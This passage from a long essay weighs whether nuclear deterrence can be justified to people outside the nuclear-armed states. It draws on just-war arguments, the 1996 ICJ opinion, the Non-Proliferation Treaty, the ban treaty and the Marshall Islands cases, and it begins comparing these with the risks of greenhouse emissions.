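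McMahan then describes two countries that face the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have scruples and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate. The enemy senses this and is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 5% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then two and a half times as likely to end up using its weapons. The objection from intentions nevertheless applies only to Sinceria.

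McMahan's simpler replacement is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks its being done in your name. Citizens of a nuclear-armed democracy support such a policy when they vote for deterrence. If disarming would have much worse consequences, they could override this objection, so the size of the risk still matters.

This seems right, so the long argument about intentions matters less than it appeared to. But McMahan's principle is mainly about what citizens of armed states may authorise. The people abroad who would go hungry have a complaint that doesn't depend on what anyone intended or authorised, because they would starve even if a false alarm started the war.

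### The case for deterrence

Joseph Nye ran American non-proliferation policy under President Carter, and wrote *Nuclear Ethics* in 1986 partly to find out whether that work had been morally justified. Both then and in 2023, he started from a paradox. To deter anyone, a nuclear weapon must have some prospect of being used, but the easier it is to use, the more likely a catastrophe becomes. The risk therefore cannot be removed entirely without losing the deterrent.

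Nye therefore accepts deterrence only if it meets conditions from the just war tradition, which requires a just and proportionate cause, limits on means, and a prudent regard for consequences. He derives five maxims from these conditions: states should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the near-term risk of nuclear war, and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. He adds ten practical principles, including stronger conventional forces, better communication in crises, and arms control negotiations.

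The 2023 essay applies the same framework to a more hostile world. Nye would like the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but thinks it should have made that promise in the 1990s. Now that Russia has invaded Ukraine, such a promise might frighten American allies into building their own nuclear weapons.

*Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, 2023) collects essays by people who have worked on nuclear policy in the United States, Britain and France. Elbridge Colby, who led the drafting of the 2018 US defence strategy, makes the boldest claim about the benefits of nuclear weapons. Two world wars killed nearly 100 million people in the first half of the twentieth century, but wars between advanced nations almost stopped after 1945. Colby argues that this is because nuclear weapons made war terrifying even to the aggressive. He doubts that wealth, liberal values or exhaustion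 can explain the change, since people had been rich, civilised and exhausted before and had still gone to war. He recounts that in an exercise in the early 1970s the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, visibly shaking, resisted pressing a simulated launch button.

There is probably a good deal of truth in this. Nye makes a similar point by imagining the leaders of August 1914 seeing the ruin of 1918 in a crystal ball. Nuclear weapons let every leader foresee the ruin a war would bring. But we cannot tell from one long peace how much of it was due to the weapons and how much to everything else that changed after 1945. Europe's great powers also avoided fighting one another from 1871 to 1914, without nuclear weapons, and that peace ended in the worst war the world had yet seen.

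Nicolas Roche and Hubert Tardy-Joubert, two French officials writing in the same collection, come closest to a justification that everyone could share. In the broadest version of deterrence they discuss, it protects all of humanity from total war between the major powers, not just the state that owns the weapons. They accept deterrence on strict terms, as the lesser evil for a period of history that should end. Nuclear weapons should have no purpose except preventing major war, no state should target civilian populations, and governments must keep working towards negotiated disarmament.

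Roberts, who helped direct President Obama's review of nuclear policy, says the duty to disarm and the duty to protect conflicted throughout the review. Obama wanted a world without nuclear weapons but refused further one-sided cuts because he judged that they would unsettle allies and weaken stability. Roberts thinks critics who recognise only the duty to disarm are avoiding the hard part of the problem.

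Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, agrees that deterrence is the best available way to prevent nuclear war, but denies that this makes it moral. He argues that a policy that leaves whole populations at the mercy of a mistake has a claim to be moral only if it leads towards security arrangements that include the enemy. He thinks the United States largely missed its chance to build such arrangements after the Soviet Union fell.

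### Rohlfing's reply

Most of these defenders justify deterrence as a practice that states will restrain and eventually outgrow. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, denies that states can restrain it in this way. In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, she calls Nye's five maxims an excellent framework but argues that deterrence fails every one.

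Self-defence is a just cause, but a defence that could bring down countries with no part in the war is disproportionate. States can't treat nuclear weapons as abnormal while they build them, plan for their use and rehearse launching them. They also can't keep harm to innocent people small when a major nuclear war could starve billions. Reducing the risk and relying less on the weapons are good aims, but Rohlfing thinks the logic of deterrence blocks both, because officials reject deep cuts or a no-first-use pledge for fear of making the threat less believable. The forces that deter a deliberate attack can also make an accidental war more likely, since leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning that could be false.

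Rehearsing a nuclear launch doesn't amount to treating the weapons as normal, and no state has used one in war since 1945. The claim that deterrence blocks arms reductions is hard to reconcile with the large cuts the United States and Russia made after the Cold War while still relying on deterrence, though it fits the last few years better. Rohlfing's objection about innocent people is the hardest to answer, because Nye's principles would make a catastrophe less likely but would do little to limit the damage if one happened.

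Nye thinks we owe future generations a high chance of survival, but not the absence of all risk. Rohlfing replies that she isn't asking for the absence of all risk either, only for a security system whose failure could not end civilisation. She proposes replacing deterrence with a legal ban on nuclear weapons, backed by strict controls on nuclear technology and the means to verify and enforce them. She says this would take a generation or more, and Nye doubts that nine rival nuclear states could agree to it any time soon. So even if Rohlfing is right about the goal, the world needs some policy for the decades before it is reached.

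In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan opposes unilateral American disarmament and accepts all ten of Nye's principles, but wants further limits. He argues that the United States should base deterrence on threats to an enemy's armed forces and leaders, and promise never to target civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on American civilians. It should not plan to use nuclear weapons where conventional ones would be enough, or threaten nuclear retaliation for anything but a nuclear attack. It should also pursue disarmament in good faith, because a threat that leaves something to chance could lead to nuclear war.

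Sagan defends these limits mainly on grounds of law, morality and credibility, but they might also help people far from the war. The soot that would cause a famine would come mostly from burning cities. A war confined to missile fields and remote bases would still be a disaster, but it would put much less smoke into the atmosphere. But many military targets and most leaders are in or near cities. Threatening leaders could also make them more willing to fire first, a danger that Sagan acknowledges and accepts.

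### People outside the bargain

A farmer in Zambia, whose country has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, is a third party to nuclear deterrence. The duty to protect that Roberts describes is owed to Americans and their allies. Roche and Tardy-Joubert consider the French arsenal democratically legitimate because French voters elect the president and, through parliament, approve the defence budget, but Zambians have no vote in France.

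Lackey calculated in 1985 that the states practising deterrence contained 33% of the world's people. With India and Pakistan, the share is now nearly half. Allies of these states add several hundred million more people, and well over three billion live outside both groups. Whether their governments have legally accepted deterrence is a separate question from whether those people benefit from it.

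Nuclear deterrence might be justifiable to the people it endangers. If nuclear weapons prevent world wars, everyone benefits, because world wars harm people far beyond the countries that start them. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, partly because the war had cut off rice from Burma. People in a country like Zambia also have some reason to be glad if American protection has kept other countries from building nuclear weapons.

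Colby's figures allow a rough test of whether such benefits are large enough. Nearly 100 million deaths in half a century is about two million a year, in a world of roughly two billion people, so great-power war killed on average one person in a thousand each year. In the largest nuclear war in the table, about 80% of people starve. If deterrence has abolished great-power wars like those, and its only harm is some chance of that nuclear war, then the average person is safer with deterrence as long as the yearly chance is below about 1 in 800. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is just low enough, while at 1% the expected deaths would be about eight times the number prevented.

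But most deaths in the world wars were in the countries doing the fighting. If a Zambian's risk from such wars was a tenth of the average, the yearly chance of nuclear war would have to be below 1 in 8,000 for deterrence to be worth it to them. This calculation favours deterrence by assuming that it prevents every great-power war. In other ways it is biased against deterrence, because many nuclear wars would be smaller than this one, people might share more food than the modellers assumed, and another world war without nuclear weapons might be deadlier than the last. Still, it suggests that deterrence could benefit people in the nuclear-armed states while leaving everybody else worse off.

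Lackey also compares deterrence with driving. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, they would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey asks whether anyone can honestly believe that deterrence will last that long without a catastrophe.

Peace between the great powers also does not justify every nuclear arsenal. India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025. According to SIPRI, India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments then took care to avoid escalation, and deterrence may well have been one reason. But a Zambian gains very little from stability between India and Pakistan, and the larger wars between them listed in the table would leave 1 to 2.5 billion people without food.

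Deterrence does worse by the standard of reciprocity. The United States and Russia threaten each other about equally, like Fletcher's two airplanes in the same sky, but Zambia threatens neither of them. Lackey, who applies Fletcher's standard to this case, adds that the armed states work hard to keep everyone else from ever being able to impose a similar risk on them. He argues that these states earn no credit for contributing to everyone's safety by choosing not to start wars, just as a driver earns none with other road users by staying sober.

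Strict reciprocity, however, could be met by giving every country nuclear weapons, which would make the risks mutual but leave everyone less safe, Zambians included. Hansson's version is more useful here because it requires the whole system to work to each person's advantage. Nuclear-armed states could move closer to meeting this requirement by paying for food reserves and emergency crops in the countries that would otherwise starve. Such help wouldn't make a nuclear war acceptable, but it would reduce deaths, and the states that create the danger can afford it. Oddly, it gets little attention in proposals for just deterrence.

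Asking whether deterrence can be justified to each person gives a more mixed answer. The Zambian farmer objects to a chance of starving because of someone else's war. A citizen of an armed state objects to disarming alone, which might bring invasion or nuclear attack. If the state has a dangerous enemy, its citizen's risk from disarming could easily be greater than the farmer's risk from one additional modest arsenal. In that case the farmer could not reasonably reject the arsenal, despite gaining almost nothing from it.

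But the citizen's objection supports only as much deterrence as the citizen's safety requires. It doesn't justify weapons that a state keeps for prestige, or an arsenal several times larger than the state needs to deter any attacker. May, who helped to run the American weapons programme, thinks the Cold War arsenals were probably more than ten times larger than deterrence required. The farmer's complaint against such forces is much stronger than the citizen's objection to giving them up, because each citizen would lose little and the farmer could be spared a famine.

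A small arsenal might be justifiable even to people who gain nothing from it if the state that owns it has a real enemy, keeps it off high alert, aims it away from cities, and is seriously trying to make it unnecessary. No state's arsenal clearly meets all of these conditions today. The two largest are far from meeting them, with around two thousand warheads ready to launch and no treaty limiting them.

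## Have states without nuclear weapons accepted deterrence?

The Zambian farmer has no vote in French or American elections, but Zambia's government can accept risks on its citizens' behalf. Some defenders of deterrence argue roughly that most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to let a few others keep theirs, so the farmer should complain to the Zambian government. Nearly every state has joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left five countries with their arsenals. Opponents point to six decades of protest votes, several lawsuits and a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

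The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Twenty-eight states sent written statements, and lawyers for both sides appeared before the court in The Hague in 1995. The judges also heard from the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from Lijon Eknilang, a councillor from Rongelap, a Pacific atoll that fallout from an American test had contaminated. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment would.

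### The 1996 opinion

The Court began by writing that the destructive power of nuclear weapons cannot be contained in space or time, that the weapons could destroy "all civilization" and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that radiation could harm future generations. So it took as given that the risk reaches everyone.

All fourteen judges agreed that no treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. But the Court also held that states need no such authorisation, because a weapon is illegal only if international law prohibits it. This is the reverse of informed consent in medicine, where a surgeon must wait for the patient to agree. Under the Court's rule, other states have to establish a prohibition, and their failure to do so is weak evidence that they have accepted deterrence.

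By 1996, treaties had banned biological and chemical weapons by name, but no general treaty had done the same for nuclear weapons. Existing agreements limited who could have them, where states could put them and how they could test them. States that defended nuclear weapons argued that these agreements showed acceptance of them. They said the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had accepted that five states possess nuclear weapons, and that accepting possession meant recognising that the owners might use them in some circumstances. The Court set out this argument without adopting it. It thought the treaties foreshadowed a general ban but did not amount to one. It also noted that when the nuclear powers promised in regional treaties not to use the weapons against Latin American and South Pacific states, they reserved a right to do so in certain cases, and that the other parties to those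 treaties did not object.

Customary law was no clearer. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents took this restraint as a sign that even nuclear states believed use was illegal. The nuclear states replied that circumstances justifying use had, fortunately, never arisen. The Court declined to pronounce on the policy of deterrence and found governments "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant. It also considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges concluded that tension between a "nascent *opinio juris*" against the weapons and a still strong adherence to deterrence kept a customary ban from emerging.

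States disagree about deterrence. Their disagreement does not support the claim that the world has accepted it, and gives little support to the claim that the world has outlawed it.

The judges then applied the ordinary laws of war, which forbid weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering and attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. No nuclear power that appeared before the Court denied that these laws cover nuclear weapons. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these laws, though it could not be certain that every possible use would break them. Britain had given the example of a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas.

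The most relevant passage for people in countries like Zambia is a short one on neutrality, the rules that protect states outside a war. Nauru, a tiny Pacific state, had argued in a parallel case that neutrality protects a state from damage that crosses its border as well as from soldiers who cross it, which is very close to the farmer's complaint. The Court agreed that neutrality applies in every international war, whatever the weapons. But it added the words "whatever its content" and never decided whether fallout on a neutral country, let alone famine, would be a violation.

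The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with a casting vote. The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war. But it could not say whether it would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake, which is the main case deterrence is meant for.

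The judges were less evenly divided than the tie suggests. IPPNW (2023), an international doctors' movement against nuclear war, points out that three of the seven dissenters, from Guyana, Sri Lanka and Sierra Leone, voted no because they wanted no exception. Judge Oda of Japan mainly objected to the Court taking the case. Only the American, British and French judges rejected the principle of general illegality. IPPNW therefore counts the vote on that principle as ten to four in effect. This may still understate support for the principle, because the four include Oda.

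The judges, including those from the United States, Britain and France, also held unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion. That duty is hard to reconcile with the idea that other states have permanently accepted the arsenals.

### Whose practice counts?

In *Declaration of Judge Shi*, Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese member of the Court, supported the opinion but objected to the role it gave deterrence. The judges had said they could not ignore a policy to which "an appreciable section of the international community" had adhered for years. Shi replied that deterrence is a tool that certain states use in their dealings with others. He argued that law should regulate that policy, "not vice versa", and that a court that adjusts the law to fit the policy confuses the two. He added that this "appreciable section"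 consisted only of nuclear-armed states and those under their protection. These states were powerful, but they were far from a large proportion of the more than 185 states in the world, all of which are equal in law.

The first of these objections probably goes too far, because states make customary law largely by pursuing their own policies. Coastal states claimed the fish within 200 nautical miles of their shores because they wanted the fish, and enough other states accepted the claim that it became law. If self-interested policy could never count, there would be little customary law. Shi's point about numbers is better, since the conduct of some forty governments cannot show what the other 150 accept.

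*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1996) takes the opposite view. Schwebel, the American judge, argued that nuclear deterrence was the practice of the five permanent members of the Security Council, supported by their allies for almost fifty years, rather than of a lone objector or a pariah. Together these states had most of the world's military and economic power and a very large share of its people. He was unimpressed by the General Assembly's resolutions. The first, in November 1961, passed by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and four of the five nuclear powers voted against it. The fifth, the Soviet Union, voted in favour less than four weeks after testing the largest bomb ever built, so a vote for such a resolution does not always reflect a sincere belief.

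A legal doctrine supports Schwebel's position. In 1969 the Court said that a practice can create customary law only if it includes the states whose interests are "specially affected". This is sensible for many subjects, since landlocked countries should not be able to make the law of coastlines by themselves. In 1995 the Court heard the argument that the nuclear powers were the specially affected states in this case, because only they could threaten to use the weapons.

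Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen answered in his 1996 dissent that a weapon that could annihilate humanity affects every state, because every state would suffer the consequences. This seems right. In the imaginary town, the quarry owner has a special interest in whether the blasting continues, but so does the family under the rock face. A country that imports most of its food may have more to fear from a nuclear winter than some countries with warheads.

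Counting governments gives Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If we count people instead, nearly half of humanity lives in a nuclear-armed state. But that only shows whose governments practise deterrence, and isn't evidence that anyone outside those states has agreed to it.

Shahabuddeen also noticed that the nuclear powers and their opponents can each block the other from changing customary law. If the laws of war already prohibited weapons with such effects in 1945, the nuclear powers needed a new custom to make them legal, and the opposition of most other states prevented one from forming. If the law did not prohibit them, opponents of the weapons needed a new custom to ban them, and the nuclear powers and their allies prevented that. In either case, the legality of nuclear weapons depends on the law before anyone had a bomb, not on whether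 the rest of the world later agreed to deterrence.

### The bargain of 1968

The best evidence that states without nuclear weapons have accepted deterrence is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members renounce nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 1995 a conference of 175 member states extended the treaty indefinitely, and membership has since grown to 191.

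Schwebel reasoned that the treaty treats the five powers' possession of nuclear weapons as legitimate until they disarm. The weapons are of little use to a state unless it deploys them, deploying them is a form of deterrence, and deterrence works only if it carries a threat. Everyone knew this in both 1968 and 1995, so the members of the treaty cannot have believed that international law forbids every threat to use nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Security Council also unanimously noted "with appreciation" the nuclear powers' promises about when they would not use the weapons, and most of those promises had exceptions.

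This is a strong argument that the law contained no complete ban. But even Schwebel, deterrence's best advocate on the Court, did not think it proved acceptance. He called the world's acceptance of deterrence "ambiguous but not meaningless", and acknowledged that most non-nuclear states had accompanied their acquiescence with "vehement protest". He thought it would be too much to say that they believed the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. He claimed only that their conduct stopped a general belief in illegality from forming, which is a weaker claim than that the world has consented to deterrence.

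Shahabuddeen read the treaty as temporary tolerance of the fact that five powers already had nuclear weapons and would need time to get rid of them. If using these weapons were part of every state's inherent right of self-defence, then about 170 states had given up an important part of that right while letting five others keep it, and even use it against them. More plausibly, they thought no state had such a right.

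That explanation doesn't fit every member. West Germany and Japan could renounce nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. For such countries, the unequal bargain made sense even if the weapons were legal. The explanation fits countries like Zambia much better, since nobody offered them the same protection.

Non-nuclear states could ask for and receive promises without accepting deterrence. Malaysia and Zimbabwe told the Court that governments went on signing non-aggression pacts long after aggression had become illegal, and nobody thinks those pacts made it legal again. Similarly, a resident of the town who persuades the quarry owner not to blast while children are walking to school has reduced the danger without agreeing to the blasting at other times.

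The treaty also covers only five of the nine arsenals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In 1998 the Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests and called on both to stop their weapons programmes. Yet a war between those two countries could leave billions of people without food, a risk that non-nuclear states did not accept in the 1968 treaty.

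Relations between the treaty's members are now poor, and their last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. These failures are weak evidence of a revolt against deterrence, because their immediate causes were other disputes. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that at the New York conference, which ended in May 2026, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over a Ukrainian power plant that Russia had occupied.

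The drafting in 2026 is more informative. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely, but the fourth revision left it out. There would have been no need to argue over that principle if non-nuclear states had already accepted permanent arsenals.

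Still, the members have stayed, although the treaty allows them to withdraw. It gives them something valuable, neighbours without nuclear weapons. Their membership is good evidence that they would rather live with nine nuclear-armed states than with thirty, but much weaker evidence that they have agreed to live with nine.

### The Marshall Islands in court

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government asked the International Court of Justice to hear cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. It complained that they were failing to negotiate disarmament, a duty the Court's judges had unanimously recognised in 1996. It did not ask the Court to declare their arsenals illegal.

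The Court can decide a case between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had given a general consent in advance. The other six had not, and cases against them never began.

In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without examining whether the defendants had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. For a dispute to exist, each defendant must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands accused it of breaking the law. The Court found the country's criticisms of nuclear-armed states at international meetings too general to meet this test. The judges divided eight to eight in the British case, and the president again cast the deciding vote. The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven.

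*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016) challenges the majority's threshold for finding that a dispute exists, then reviews decades of General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what states believe the law to be. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, Ranganathan finds it hard not to see the judgments as part of the Court's longer habit of using technicalities to avoid nuclear cases. In 1974 the Court declined to decide Australia's and New Zealand's complaints about French tests in the Pacific, because France had said it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In 1995, when France planned underground tests, the Court dismissed New Zealand's request to reopen the case.

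In the Marshall Islands' case, the judges remarked that the country had "special reasons for concern" about nuclear disarmament. BASIC, a London think tank, suggests that this could widen the class of specially affected states to include some that have suffered from the weapons, such as Japan and Kazakhstan. That would support Shahabuddeen's argument, but the judges' comment was only a remark in a case that the islands lost.

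A government that loses because its complaint was too vague could make a more precise one and sue again. Britain prevented this in February 2017 by excluding cases about nuclear weapons from its consent to be sued, unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took part. A non-nuclear state therefore needs a nuclear power's consent to challenge it in court over weapons it keeps without anyone's consent. Because a nuclear power can so easily avoid being sued, the lack of a judgment against it is little evidence of what other states have accepted.

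### The ban

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and almost all of their allies did not take part in the negotiations. Members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another state's nuclear weapons or help anyone do any of these things. The ban on threats rules out deterrence, so a country that joins cannot keep relying on an ally's nuclear threats.

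The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. AllAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, more than half of the world's countries. Roughly 1.8 billion people live in the member countries, about half of all people outside the nuclear-armed states and their alliances. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that Zambia signed in September 2019 but had not ratified by March 2026.

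On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in 2018. A state can exempt itself from a new customary rule by persistently objecting to it, and these statements probably achieve that. But a state has no reason to exempt itself in advance from a rule against deterrence unless it knows that many other states want one.

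Fewer states have ratified the ban treaty than voted for it, which is a weakness in its supporters' case too. Some parliaments are slow, and some governments may have found voting for the treaty easier than joining it. The Marshall Islands, which depends on the United States for its defence, voted in favour but has not signed. Its lawsuits make it hard to believe that it stays out because it is content with nuclear weapons.

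The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which every nuclear-armed state except China has joined. In 2018 the Committee concluded in its General Comment 36, on the right to life, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for that right and may be an international crime. It also told states to stop developing the weapons and to destroy their stockpiles. The Court had been more cautious in 1996. According to the United Nations' summary of the opinion (1996), the judges thought that the laws of war, not the covenant alone, determine whether a nuclear weapon takes life arbitrarily.

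General comments are not binding, and because experts write them, they are only indirect evidence of what governments believe. But General Comment 36 concerns a right that belongs to the farmer, not to the Zambian state. If the Committee is correct, a government could not waive that right.

The ban treaty's members have also become more explicit about deterrence. According to *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu 2025), they declared at their March 2025 meeting that deterrence depends on the existence of a nuclear risk "which threatens the survival of all". They held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president, Xolisa Mabhongo, came from South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. Mabhongo told delegates that it defied credibility to suppose that states could keep the weapons forever and never use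 them, even by accident.

The conference ended with a declaration, adopted by consensus, in which the members challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and said that policies based on it create "unacceptable nuclear risks". *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that they also called nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state. The question in 1996 was whether a state may threaten or use nuclear weapons. The wording of the 2026 declaration is significant because the members objected to the risk itself, which they bear even if nobody ever decides to start a nuclear war. However, consensus is not surprising among states that have already banned the weapons, and the declaration will not persuade Moscow or Washington.

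### States that ask for protection

More than thirty states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Several have moved closer to deterrence since the ban treaty opened. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025 President Macron offered to discuss French nuclear protection with other European governments. The same week, Belgium, Germany and Norway skipped a meeting of the ban treaty's members, although they had observed earlier ones. Kuramitsu cites a NATO diplomat who said the allies had agreed to stay away.

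Japan may be moving in the same direction, although it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"; Kawasaki, 2026) describes a debate there about revising the country's long-standing refusal to let anyone bring nuclear weapons onto its territory. Kawasaki, a campaigner, opposes the change, but the debate among Japanese politicians suggests that some of them want more protection.

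These allies have given the clearest acceptance on record. Swedes had lived outside NATO for 75 years, so they knew the alternative when their government applied to join an alliance that openly relies on nuclear weapons, and their parliament approved. People who live near a dangerous neighbour may reasonably think that a nuclear guarantee makes them safer, and they may be right, so critics of deterrence should not dismiss this acceptance as mere pressure from Washington.

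But Sweden accepted deterrence only for itself. In the imaginary town, some residents might agree to the blasting because the quarry owner supplies them with cheap stone, but they could not give the owner permission to throw rocks at the people next door. The allies also gain protection that Zambia does not, so their choice is poor evidence of what Zambians would choose.

### Who has accepted what

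About 80 states are not nuclear-armed, allied with a nuclear-armed state, or members of the ban treaty. Of these, 26 have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Most of the others have neither asked for nuclear protection nor renounced deterrence by treaty. Some may privately think that deterrence keeps the peace, and some may fear offending a powerful trading partner. Because their silence could have either motive, it is weak evidence that they accept deterrence. Many of these states also express a view by voting for disarmament resolutions in the General Assembly.

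A sceptic could reply that such votes demand little of a government, and that governments that found the risk intolerable would impose sanctions on the nuclear powers or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is partly right, since most governments do seem to care more about trade and debt than about nuclear weapons. But sanctions against the United States or China would ruin a small economy well before they led to any disarmament, and leaving the treaty would make it easier for more states to build bombs. A government may reject both options because they would leave its people worse off. Even if it considers the risk small, that judgment about priorities does not give anyone permission to impose the risk.

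Acceptance also means little if refusing would change nothing. A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it. Austria and Mexico have refused nuclear deterrence as formally as any state can, but their people would go just as hungry after a nuclear war as people in countries that said nothing. Because states are exposed to this risk whether or not they accept it, their exposure is not evidence that they agreed to it.

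Non-nuclear states outside the alliances have accepted something much narrower than deterrence as the nuclear powers practise it. Through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, they agreed to tolerate five existing arsenals while the owners negotiated their elimination. They made no such agreement about the other four arsenals, and 75 states have since rejected all nine. Anyone who cites this record as a precedent for a new danger should also accept the treaty's terms, which include a duty to negotiate an end to the danger. The nuclear powers have had that duty since 1970 and have not fulfilled it.

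## Are greenhouse emissions an accepted risk or a recognised wrong?

Greenhouse emissions look like a stronger precedent than nuclear weapons because every state emits greenhouse gases, including those that complain most about climate change, while only nine states have nuclear arsenals. If a universal practice could show that the world accepts a danger, this one would. But almost every state has also joined treaties that promise to limit the danger, and since 2019 several courts have held that governments must do more about it.

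### How bad warming could get

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of governments' climate policies with their goals. According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), the October 2026 edition projects that current policies would warm the world by 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, or 2.6°C if every country kept its latest pledge. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even on the most ambitious path still available, warming would reach 1.7–1.8°C in the middle of the century before falling.

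UNEP usually reports the level of warming that the world has about a two-in-three chance of staying below. A projection of 2.8°C therefore means there is roughly a one-in-three chance of warming above that level.

Emissions are almost certain to kill some people, whereas nuclear deterrence might never kill anyone. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that extra heat would kill about 83 million people by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, and about 9 million if it warmed by 2.4°C. These figures leave out deaths from floods, hunger and war. In Endörfer's terms, deaths from emissions are foreseeable, like deaths in traffic, so they count against emitting even on the ex post view that permitted the reservoir.

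Global catastrophe is harder to assess. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the unlikely extremes could matter more than the likely outcomes. In a 2011 example, greenhouse gases settle at about twice their pre-industrial level, and two probability curves both give about a 15% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 5°C. But the chance of more than 10°C is about 1 in 100,000 on the "thin-tailed" curve and about 1 in 50 on the "fat-tailed" one. Because the curves nearly agree about moderate warming, evidence about it does little to show which curve is right.

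Weitzman also proved that if the damage grows fast enough as its probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this depends on assuming people would give up almost anything to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin. Yet the world spends very little on stopping asteroids. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range of warming they expect. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 5°C of warming at only about 5%. Weitzman's figures are probably too high, but a few per cent is still a large chance of so much warming.

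Nobody has worked out in any detail what such a world would do to people. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, criticised this gap and defined a global catastrophe as one that kills a quarter of humanity and severely disrupts systems such as food supply. They noted that about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and that some two billion could by 2070 if emissions and population both grew quickly. They worried most about what might follow from failed harvests and extreme weather, including wars between nuclear-armed states. They gave no probability of catastrophe. Critics replied that researchers had already spent too much effort on scenarios with implausibly high emissions.

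The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century. He gave nuclear war the same odds. Both figures are one person's judgment, but if they are roughly right, the two precedents carry a similar risk of that outcome, even though warming does far more damage short of it.

### Blankets and jewellery

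The best defence of emitting is that fossil fuels have done great good, much of it for poor people. The World Bank calculates that nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades, and China powered its growth in that period mostly with coal. Synthetic fertiliser, made largely from natural gas, helps feed nearly half of humanity. Even the Zambian farmer gains from fertiliser and the diesel lorries that deliver it. Hansson's test requires an equitable system that benefits everyone exposed to the risk, and emissions have a much stronger initial case than deterrence on benefit.

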